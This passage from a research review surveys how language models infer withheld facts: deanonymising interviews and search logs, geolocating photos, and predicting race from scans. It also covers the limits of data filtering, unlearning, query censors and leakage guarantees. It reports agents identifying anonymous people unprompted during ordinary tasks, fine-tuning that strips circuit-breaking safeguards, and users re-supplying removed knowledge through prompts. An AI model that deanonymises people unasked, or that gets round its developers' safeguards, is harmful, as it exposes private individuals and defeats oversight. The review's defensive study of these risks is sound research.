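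Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each one described. The five best of their 15 model set-ups identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. With web search switched off, three models identified 15% to 28%. An oracle without search can therefore sometimes recognise a person from the clues in a prompt and its memory of public information.

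Removing names from the interviews helped only a little. Wen and Li tested this on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Masking names and similar details reduced average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones reduced average accuracy to 34.2%. Some reasoning models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and kept the candidate who fit the remaining clues.

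A model may identify someone even when nobody asks it to. Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary analysis tasks involving one anonymous source and one source with names. Claude 4.5 matched the anonymous person to the right name in 16 of 20 cases. A developer cannot prevent this just by having the model refuse requests to identify people. An instruction to protect privacy did make it less frequent, but the agents also performed somewhat worse on the task.

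### When most people have no match

In the Netflix and Hacker News tests, every person had a match among the candidates, which someone searching real data usually can't count on. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without that advantage. European law requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, and the researchers tried to find particular people in a sample of this data. They collected names and biographical details from public sources such as conference programmes, then had Google's model Gemini look for matching searches. The data came in fragments of at most three searches, and the researchers didn't know whether any of their targets were in it.

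The researchers looked for 98,501 people and proposed matches for 1,972. Google compared these with the accounts behind the searches and found 93 correct and 1,118 wrong. The other 761 were unclear, often because the user had not signed in. Of the matches that Google could judge at least partly, 5.7% were correct. Google's parent company funded the study, but its staff did not design it or choose how to search for people.

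The researchers calculate that each correct match took about three hours of work, or €105, which they consider too cheap to deter an attacker. This figure understates an attacker's difficulty, because only Google could say which 93 matches were correct. The researchers' confidence ratings did not reliably identify correct matches. They reviewed about 175 matches by hand and rated their confidence in 58 of them at 4 or 5 out of 5, but Google confirmed only 16 of the 175.

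Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision depends on the share of people who have a match, π:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Suppose a system correctly identifies 50% of people who have a match (T), misidentifies 1% of them (F), and names someone for 1% of people who have no match (N). If everyone has a match, 98% of the system's answers are correct. If one person in a hundred has a match, only 33% are correct, and if one in a thousand does, about 5% are. T, F and N are the same in all three cases, but in the last two, most of the answers are false alarms about people who have no match.

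Using this formula, Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their system would still have a recall of 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To achieve this, the system could wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million people without a match. They tested it on only 5,000 such people. Even if it made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, and then more than 98% of its answers would be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the system makes few false matches, but it is far too small to show how the system would perform when matches are this rare.

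### Where a photograph was taken

Models that accept images can infer a location from vegetation, buildings or road markings. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California and used the GPS coordinates recorded by their phones as the correct answers. Californian privacy law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 564 metres. On average, the reasoning models' first guess was that accurate 11.61% of the time. Excluding Claude models, which often gave no usable address, the models were about twice as accurate as 268 people without special training.

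In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 525 outdoor photographs from around the world after removing famous landmarks and other direct indications of place. Gemini 3 Flash located 25.71% of them within one kilometre and 58.48% within 25 kilometres, at about 17 cents per image. A random point on land has about a 1 in 47 million chance of falling within one kilometre of the right place.

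A scene's general appearance usually revealed only the broad region, while small details let the model find the exact place. When the researchers edited a few of these details to suggest somewhere else, the share of photographs located within one kilometre of their true location fell to 3.81%. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 models did poorly on generic street images but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media.

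### Race in medical scans

A predictor may use evidence that experts do not see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained specialised image models that accurately predicted patients' recorded race from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from such images. If a hospital deleted race from its records, its scans would therefore still contain evidence of it, and a radiologist who checked them would not normally notice.

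A later study, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested the same idea on ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well, including at other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and that ability did not transfer well between hospitals. The experiments suggested that the models relied on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. For example, if one group's patients were older on average, a model that could estimate age would have a weak clue to race. The study shows how an inference can work in one population and fail in another where the correlations are different. It doesn't refute the X-ray result, which concerned different images.

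### Events after the training cutoff

A future event is a useful stand-in for a withheld fact because no document can state its outcome yet. Researchers can ask a model about events after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and wait to see whether it was right. Waiting is slow, so many instead ask the model to forecast already known outcomes as if from an earlier date.

This shortcut can make memory look like inference. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training data end in 2024 may remember the answer. If it remembers the answers to 40% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right, it will score 76%, and readers can't tell from the score alone that its forecasts are only slightly better than a coin toss.

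The withheld answer can also reach the model through its prompt. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that historical data may include revisions made after the simulated forecast date. For instance, an economic figure for 2023 may have been corrected in 2024. Restricting the documents to those available on the forecast date solves this problem but does not remove any later information in the model's weights.

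Because of such leaks, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) urges caution about claims that language models forecast at least as well as people. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports that models without outside evidence became less accurate on questions from after their training cutoff. It also warns that models with recent cutoffs can look stronger than they are. For example, GPT-5.4's training data ran to August 2025 and overlapped with much of the test.

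Memory may not explain the whole drop in accuracy on later questions. A model's background knowledge also becomes less useful as the world changes, so even a model that had not memorized any answers could do worse on them. Unpublished scientific results would allow a cleaner test, since they could concern a fact that does not change with time.

Contamination affects the identification studies as well. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments and found that they had memorised only a few common links and quotations. Lermen and colleagues note that their system did better when the model reasoned for longer, which suggests that it was not relying on memory alone. This is fairly weak evidence, because longer reasoning may also help a model retrieve and combine what it remembers. Of Shi and colleagues' 525 photographs, 479 came from existing datasets that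 the models might have seen in training. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their own photographs.

Wen and Li partly separated the effects of memory and search. In 184 interviews where Kimi K3 correctly identified the person, it had searched for the person's name before it could have read it in any result. When they reran these interviews without search, it still identified 81% of the people. Kimi K3 had presumably learned about these people in training, but no training document could have linked the artificial interviews to them, so the model had to infer who they were from the clues. Memory of a person's biography is auxiliary information for such an inference, unlike a memorized test answer, which makes inference unnecessary.

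### Confident answers about one person

When a model is 85% accurate across a population, the chance that its answer about a particular person is right can be higher or lower than 85%, because some people leave many clues and others hardly any. A user who wants to know about one person therefore needs the model to detect whether that person has left enough clues.

Some models can judge fairly well which of their answers are correct. Wen and Li asked models to label their confidence in each name. For the six best set-ups with search, only 18% to 45% of all names were correct, but 89% to 97% of those marked "High" or "Very High" were. The labels' reliability varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it chose "Very High" but only 44% of the time when it chose "High". DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "Very High" answers were 99% correct with search but 55% correct without it, so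 a user who had learned to trust that label with search would be badly misled without it.

These figures also come from interviews that each described a real person with a public profile. The precision formula implies that the same confident answers would be wrong more often among people without one. A model's explanation may not help the user spot these mistakes. *GeoRC* (2026) compares models with champion players of a location-guessing game and finds that models may come close to the players' accuracy but are much worse at explaining which details justify the answer.

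A wrong inference can also harm someone. Ko and colleagues note that once an anonymous search history is linked to a name, searches about illness, debt or legal trouble become part of that person's record. If the name is wrong, the searches are added to a stranger's record. In Wen and Li's tests, when the search results included the right person but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

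Protective measures can cause the same harm. Editing a photograph to suggest a different town may protect the person who took it, but a stalker who believes the false location could look for the victim there and find someone else. Wen and Li raise this objection to defences for text, arguing that redirecting an attacker towards an unrelated person shifts the harm without removing it.

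## What removing data from training achieves

Developers can try to prevent such inferences with data filtering, which removes documents or passages on a subject before training, or with unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it had learned. In the most successful experiments, filtered models could recall little about the removed subject and remained about as capable in others. These results are much weaker evidence about whether a strong model could infer the missing facts from the remaining text.

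### How developers filter training data

The developer first defines the forbidden subject, usually with examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) started from 24,453 papers related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. The threat papers contained "proxy" knowledge, which is related to dangerous work but is itself fairly harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content and tried to keep biology, because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

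Next, the developer needs a classifier, a program that estimates whether a document concerns the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from the threat papers, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In some versions, a small language model trained on labelled examples reviewed the flagged documents and cleared those it classified as harmless. Looking up words takes very little computation, which matters with 410 million documents to check. Even the most computationally demanding version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

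A classifier that does well on test documents can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers that detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large language model with written instructions about what to flag did best on artificial documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

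The developer then chooses a threshold score, above which the filter removes a document, and trains the model on the remaining documents. Ideally, the developer also trains an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data and tests both models on the forbidden subject and on neighbouring subjects worth keeping. The tests on neighbouring subjects are needed because a model that had learned nothing at all would also show no knowledge of the forbidden subject.

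### Choosing a threshold when forbidden text is rare

Suppose a collection contains a million documents and 1,000 of them concern the forbidden subject. The table shows what three possible thresholds might do.

| Threshold | Share of forbidden documents removed | Share of harmless documents removed | Forbidden documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 8% | 20 | 79,920 |
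| Medium | 80% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 |

With the low threshold, almost 99% of the documents the developer removes are harmless, because harmless documents outnumber forbidden ones by 999 to 1. Raising the threshold keeps most of those harmless documents but leaves far more forbidden text in the collection.

The low threshold resembles the term list in *Deep Ignorance*, which caught 98% of the forbidden documents in a test and removed 8.42% of the main training documents. In that test, 44% of the documents it flagged were forbidden. That share would be much lower in ordinary web text, because more than a third of the test documents were forbidden. Nobody knows what proportion of the training documents was forbidden, but if it was one in a thousand, the filter would have left about 8,200 forbidden documents among the 410 million.

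O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much data rather than too little. To limit the damage in the final phase of training, one version of their filter replaced the removed documents with others that the term list had flagged but the second classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of science in the data roughly constant.

### A language model without papers on biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One model was trained on all the data. For another, a "strong" filter removed every document with two or more of the listed terms. A "weak" filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last 50 billion tokens it kept documents that the second classifier judged harmless.

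The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the four options alone, without seeing the question. They also ran a version that hid the options, had the model score the probability of each answer separately, and compared the scores.

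| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat questions, options visible | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Threat questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | varies |

The filtered models still scored nine or ten points above chance when they could see the answer options, but did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. They may have learned tricks for multiple-choice tests, or they may have known enough general biology to rule out some wrong answers, which would be a modest form of inference from retained knowledge. The scores don't distinguish between these two explanations.

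Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that test-taking tricks can affect scores a great deal. They trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the threat papers, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further. Scores often rose instead, although false papers should not teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

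The most impressive result is that filtered models resisted later fine-tuning better than models with safeguards added after training. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and earlier safeguards consistently failed within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the threat papers for up to 10,000 steps. They also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores on threat questions stayed the same.

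This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since a little training tends to revive knowledge that has only been suppressed. But the researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers expect finding good training material to be a bigger obstacle, because the documents and questions for the WMDP benchmarks had cost more than $200,000 to prepare.

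Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents. If they are right, it should work best on facts with few correlated data and worst on general truths that correlate with much of the training data.

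### Filtering words and isolating knowledge

Chen and colleagues got a smaller effect at Anthropic. Their chosen filter lowered a model's score on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The model showed no significant loss in other subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology. They left it to future work to measure how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or prompting could restore.

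Removing whole documents wastes permitted text if only a few words in each are forbidden. It can also miss short passages from which a model learns more than one would expect. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Their method therefore filters individual tokens. One version lets the model read the forbidden tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other replaces them with a placeholder, which makes the surrounding text harder to follow but stops the model from using the hidden tokens to predict that text.

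The largest model in the study had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering with placeholders, it predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. After filtering of whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

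The gap between filtered and unfiltered models in predicting medical text grew with model size. This is some evidence that medicine is not easy to reconstruct from biology, since one might expect the gap to shrink if larger models were much better at it. The evidence is not strong, because all these models were tiny by current standards and the filtered models also kept improving as they grew, only more slowly. Predicting medical text also requires medical vocabulary, so a model that had never learned the name of a disease could do badly even if it could work out what causes the disease.

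Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps, so a developer who wants a version for virologists has to train a second model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative that AE Studio developed with the company. The method adds a removable group of artificial neurons to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the training changes only the virology neurons. Deleting them afterwards removes most of what the model learned from the text.

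With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible models, because each subject's group can be kept or deleted. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject, both at removing the knowledge and at making it hard to restore. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. They also warn that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

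Like filtering, this alternative is weak against correlated data. Text that is relevant to virology but doesn't look like it would train the general part of the network, which is kept. Both methods depend on a person or program recognising the relevant text, which is not feasible for data like the number lists in the subliminal-learning experiments.

### Genome models without viral data

Evo 2 is a biological model that learned to predict DNA sequences much as a language model predicts words. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. But a virus depends on its host's cells to read its genes, so viral and host genes follow many of the same rules. The remaining genomes may therefore carry information about the excluded ones.

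*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out ways to test the exclusion of data from training, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The researchers fine-tune the model on some sequences of the excluded kind and check whether it gets better at others of that kind. Before and after fine-tuning, they measure how well it predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus would cause.

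The measurements before fine-tuning are the most relevant to inferential leakage. At that point the model has seen none of the excluded genomes, apart from any that the filter missed, so an accurate prediction would have to draw on data from other organisms. For some of these tests, however, the researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's activations. The probe learns from labelled viruses, so its success would show that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model could use it without help.

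Low scores can also be misleading, because a model could do badly either from lacking the data or from being weak in general. *ViroBench* (2026), which scores several versions of Evo on viral genomes, is one such test. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need an otherwise identical model that was also trained on the excluded genomes, much as *Deep Ignorance* has an unfiltered language model for comparison. Without one, they know what data the model lacked but not what it could infer.

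### Facts that the remaining facts imply

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted answer less probable. This can remove a single fact fairly cleanly, but other facts may still imply it.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. A model has to unlearn the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still contains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier, anyone who gets both from the model can deduce the unlearned one.

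A slightly larger family shows how the deletions add up. Suppose Wyatt has a sister, Nora, and the model knows the following facts.

| Facts that together imply that Wyatt is Camila's child | What the developer must delete |
|---|---|
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | This fact |
| Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier | At least one of the two |
| Wyatt's sister is Nora, and Nora's mother is Camila | At least one of the two |

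To block every deduction, the developer has to delete three facts besides the original one. Each additional sibling about whom the model knows the same two things requires at least one more deletion. The developer can choose which fact in each pair to delete, but either choice removes something true and possibly useful, such as who Nora's mother is.

Wu and colleagues define success formally. Let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts it loses, R a set of logical rules and Ω(K∖U, R) everything that the rules can derive from the remaining facts. The model has "deeply" unlearned a fact k if

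k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

A set of deletions that prevents a fact k from being deduced is minimal if restoring any one of the deleted facts would make k deducible again. In a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details about 100 invented people, a minimal set could contain more than ten facts.

Researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models, with 55 facts to forget one at a time. Removing only the fact itself was easy, and gradient ascent did so with little other damage. Removing the facts that implied it was much harder. Success was measured against a minimal set, meaning a smallest group of facts whose removal would prevent the model from deducing the target. In the best result, gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B deleted at least 80% of a minimal set but also deleted an average of 23% of the other facts in the data, or roughly 160 facts. No method deleted at least 80% of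 a minimal set while keeping 80% of the rest.

Even 80% is a lenient standard, because the fact can still be deduced if a method leaves part of every minimal set in place. But a developer who asked the model only about Camila's child would have concluded that unlearning had worked.

These results may overstate what the models themselves can infer, because Wu and colleagues applied the rules with a separate program. The experiments with invented birth years showed that a model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. The danger is greater if a user collects the facts and does the reasoning.

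In another respect, the results understate the problem, because the rules cover only strict deductions about family ties and the data also contain weaker clues. In these invented families, children mostly have their father's surname and were usually born in the same state as a parent. An observer could use these clues to guess who belongs to which family, even after a deletion that met the formal definition. In a real family, though, Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier relationship, so one of the "strict" deductions would be only probable.

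Later studies have made the tests less dependent on fixed rules. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) proposes extracting the facts related to a forgotten one from a model, then having a powerful language model judge how much they still reveal about it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the unwanted fact to decide which supporting facts to remove. Filtering data before training involves the same difficulty of deciding which supporting facts to remove.

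### Facts supplied in the prompt

A user can also give a model the knowledge that its developers removed. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limits even perfect unlearning, where the model never saw the forbidden material.

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can answer questions about tigers again. To prevent this, the developers would have to remove the underlying ideas too, but the model needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. School chemistry and dangerous recipes also share underlying ideas.

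Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users send to a model and what it sends back. They ran no experiments, and their argument applies only to models that are good at learning from a prompt. The argument also matters less when the user must already know a lot. A user can define a tiger in one sentence, but a user who wanted a complicated procedure might have to supply most of it.

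O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest case by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of threat papers and putting the relevant abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models did well, even though they had never trained on such material. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

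In this test the answer was in the prompt, so the models had to understand it but not infer anything new. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. That point is reasonable for a single abstract, but less reassuring for an oracle that can search on its own and combine many documents, none of which states the answer.

A company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model without sensitive material and give it a database of that material only when it works for trusted users.

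### Whether anyone has tested re-derivation

Recalling a fact is different from re-deriving it, which means working it out from other knowledge, given the time and ability to reason. None of these filtering experiments tested re-derivation by a strong reasoning model. O'Brien and colleagues used models that weren't trained as assistants and compared the probabilities of ready-made answers. Chen and colleagues also relied on multiple-choice questions for weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford collected written answers to health questions, but from models too small to reason well. The judge in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* comes closer because it is a powerful model, but researchers have already selected the relevant facts for it, while a filtered model would have to find them itself.

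A benchmark made up mostly of facts that nobody could derive would make filtering look safer than it is. Some questions in WMDP-Bio are about what researchers observed in a particular experiment, which may be impossible to work out from general biology. A model that fails on these questions might still be able to derive other facts that follow from basic principles.

People discovered most hazardous science while knowing less than a filtered model would retain, which suggests that a sufficiently capable system could rediscover some of it. But they also had laboratories, and a system that only answers questions can't run experiments, so its success would depend on how much of the original discovery came from reasoning rather than measurement.

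A direct test would require two strong reasoning models, identical except that one was trained on filtered data. Researchers would filter out a harmless subject and sort questions about it in advance into those that can be answered by combining the remaining documents and those that need a missing measurement. They would then give both models plenty of time to reason, without search. If the filtered model did well only on the first group, it would probably be deriving the answers. If it did well on both, the filter had probably missed some documents.

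Such a test would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000 for models that were weak by 2025 standards. The large AI companies have the money, and some already filter their training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of a model whose weights it released. But outsiders know too little about the companies' training data to judge whether a filtered commercial model could work out what its developers removed.

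## How an oracle's answers reveal what it holds back

Filtering and unlearning don't help when a system needs a fact it must withhold from users. An assistant can't plan around a hospital appointment it doesn't know about, and a statistics office can't calculate an average salary without individual salaries. The operator therefore leaves the fact in the system and tries to control the answers. Blocking answers that state the fact is not enough, because users can also infer it from permitted answers, and sometimes from a refusal.

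### Two averages and one salary

Database designers faced this problem decades before language models. The textbook chapter *Inference Control* gives an example from its author's university department, which once had only one female full professor. Anyone could have found her salary by asking for the average salary of all professors and then the average for the men. Suppose the 12 professors earn £90,000 on average and the 11 men among them average £89,000. The department pays its professors £1,080,000 in total and the men £979,000, so the woman earns £101,000.

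A rule against questions about small groups would not prevent this, because both groups are large. The system would also have to refuse pairs of questions whose groups differ by only a few people. Even then, users would have other ways to infer withheld facts. In the late 1970s, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz found that users can usually construct permitted questions that together reveal any forbidden statistic. Their result applies when the minimum group size is less than a quarter of the total and the system has no other restrictions.

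The system could instead record what each user has learned and refuse any question whose answer would let that user infer a withheld fact. *Inference Control* cautions that the computation required grows with the record, often exponentially, and that the operator can rarely be sure that two users aren't sharing answers or that one person hasn't registered twice.

Combining answers from separate systems can also reveal what one of them withholds, and an oracle's developer has no control over what other oracles will answer. A British service told drug companies how much doctors prescribed while disguising which doctor was which. By 2015 a competitor was offering similar data disguised in a different way, and a company with access to both could occasionally work out what a particular doctor prescribed.

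### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose a system has told a user that three colleagues earn £150,000 in total, and the user asks for the highest of the three salaries. The system answers unless the answer would reveal somebody's exact salary. If the highest salary is £70,000, it can say so, because the user still doesn't know who earns it or how the other two divide the remaining £80,000. The only revealing answer is £50,000, since all three must then earn the same. So if the system refuses, the user can infer that each of them earns exactly £50,000.

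A refusal can leak information if the system looks at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse. In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a model in which refusals provably leak nothing. The system decides using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. The user can therefore work out in advance whether the system will refuse, so the refusal adds no information. Once such a system has given the total, it always refuses to give the highest salary, even when the answer is £70,000 and would be harmless to reveal.

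A language model's refusals are less regular, but Bayes' rule applies to them too. Suppose a company's assistant declines to discuss an employee's health 95% of the time when the employee has a certain illness and 5% of the time otherwise. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 19. If 10% of employees have the illness, a colleague who gets a refusal should raise their estimate of the probability that the employee has it from 10% to 68%.

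### Censors that withhold harmless answers

Controlled query evaluation is a systematic method for preventing such inferences. A program called a censor filters a database's answers to users according to a written policy. The AIhub article *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* explains that an engineer only has to state in logical rules what must stay confidential. For example, a rule could prevent users from learning which patients a hospital has admitted. A rule that hid whether the hospital had admitted anyone would be pointless, because everyone knows that hospitals have patients.

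Everything a censor discloses must follow from the real data, and all of it together must comply with the policy. A censor is optimal if it could not disclose anything more without breaking the policy. The same data may have several optimal censors. *Controlled Query Evaluation in DL-Lite through Epistemic Protection Policies*, by Cima, Lembo and colleagues, gives the example of a company that holds a customer's name, Ann, and her date of birth. The policy forbids disclosing both, because together they could identify her. One optimal censor discloses the name and another discloses the date. To avoid choosing arbitrarily between them, the system discloses only what every optimal censor would disclose, so it withholds both facts, although the policy allows disclosing either one alone.

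Formally, answers preserve confidentiality if they could also have come from a database that contained nothing the policy forbids revealing. To meet this standard, a censor must withhold some harmless answers, because if it withheld answers only when there was a secret, each refusal would prove that a secret existed.

Cima and colleagues prove that their system passes this test for simple questions but not for questions that contain "or". Ann's case shows how it can fail. Suppose a user asks whether the customer is called Ann or was born on 4 May, her real date of birth. Every optimal censor discloses one of these facts, so the system answers yes. But if the user asks about the name and the date separately, it confirms neither. If only one of the two facts were in the database, the system would have confirmed it, so the user can conclude that both are true. A stricter version of the system,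 which answers only from the facts that all optimal censors share, passes the test for both kinds of question.

For some policies, the best known methods take time that grows exponentially with the amount of data. If the rules don't refer to one another in a circle, the system can use ordinary database queries, which are fast.

A censor of this kind could guard a database that an oracle consults, but not the oracle's own weights, because nobody can list the facts in them or write down every rule that connects those facts. Strict logical rules also miss weak clues like the skin cream in the earlier example. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* criticises existing protections that only stop users from reconstructing a hidden value exactly. It adopts a stricter standard called full deniability, under which the answers must reveal nothing about the sensitive data.

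### Measuring impermissible leakage

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) apply similar ideas to language models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Because individually permitted answers can together reveal a forbidden one, they judge a model by how much more strongly a user believes the forbidden answer after the conversation, even if no single reply would look harmful to a reviewer.

Their measure is called impermissible information leakage:

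leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)]

Here p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities that the user gives the forbidden answer before and after the conversation. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Before | After | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 9.21 | 0.09 |

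In the first two rows, the user's belief rises ninefold, so the logarithm is the same in both. But the first user is now nearly sure of the forbidden answer, while the second still thinks it very unlikely. Multiplying by p(after) makes the first case count a hundred times as much as the second.

The third row shows a disadvantage of this weighting. A user who narrows a million equally likely candidates to a hundred has obtained two-thirds of the information needed to identify the right one, yet the measured leakage is only 0.09 nats. If the user can check a hundred candidates by other means, this value greatly understates how serious the leakage is.

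The measure also differs from mutual information, which counts any change in the user's uncertainty. If a conversation leaves the user convinced of a harmless wrong answer to a dangerous question, the developer has no reason to worry. Glukhov and colleagues therefore count only belief in forbidden answers.

### Information censorship and its cost

Glukhov and colleagues propose a guarantee they call information censorship. It requires the expected leakage over k questions to be at most ε, whichever k questions the user chooses. It covers every user whose starting beliefs are on a list the developer has drawn up. As with Pufferfish privacy, the guarantee may fail for a user with auxiliary information that the list leaves out.

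Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so they show how to build the guarantee from single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most

kε + a term for how the answers depend on one another

The second term is zero if the answers are independent given the forbidden fact. The term matters in cases like the earlier coin toss, where ε was zero for each document alone.

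They also describe a simple mechanism that meets the limit for single answers. With probability t, the system returns its real answer, and otherwise it returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. If L is the most that any single uncensored answer could be expected to leak, the developer sets

t = ε / L

or t = 1 if L is already below ε. The empty replies leak nothing, because their frequency doesn't depend on the secret. The real answers leak at most L and appear a fraction t of the time, so the expected leakage is at most t × L, which is ε.

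Suppose L is 2 nats and the developer allows 0.1 nats per answer. Then t is 5%, and the system leaves 19 out of 20 questions unanswered. If the developer instead allows 0.1 nats in total over 20 questions, and the answers don't depend on one another in the way described above, t falls to 0.25%, or one real answer in 400. An empty reply is useless to an honest user, so the system keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness wherever the developer applies the mechanism.

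The limit also holds only on average, so with t at 5%, one in 20 users who ask the most revealing question gets the full answer. Nobody knows how to calculate L for a real language model, because that requires finding the worst case among all possible questions and all listed starting beliefs. The mechanism is therefore more useful as a proof that the guarantee is possible than as a practical design.

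A better mechanism might cost less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism with this guarantee limits what honest users can learn. Let U be what an honest user wants to know and F the answer to the forbidden question. A reply can tell the user about U in two ways. It can carry information about F that also bears on U, or it can carry information about U that F would not supply. Information about F consists of at most ε about forbidden answers, plus whatever the reply reveals about permitted ones. Information of the other kind cannot exceed H(U|F), the uncertainty about U that would remain if the user knew F. Therefore

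information about U ≤ ε + information about permitted answers + H(U|F)

Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether a customer can safely take a drug, and this depends entirely on an illness that the oracle must keep confidential. Then H(U|F) is zero, and the oracle can give the pharmacist at most ε of information beyond what it can reveal about permitted answers, such as illnesses that aren't confidential. If the pharmacist asks about opening hours instead, the customer's illness is irrelevant, so H(U|F) equals the pharmacist's whole uncertainty and the theorem imposes no real restriction.

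An oracle therefore loses more usefulness when the knowledge it withholds is closely tied to useful knowledge. The loss should be small for a password, which has little to do with most questions, and large for dangerous chemistry, which is closely related to ordinary chemistry.

### Secrets in a model's prompt

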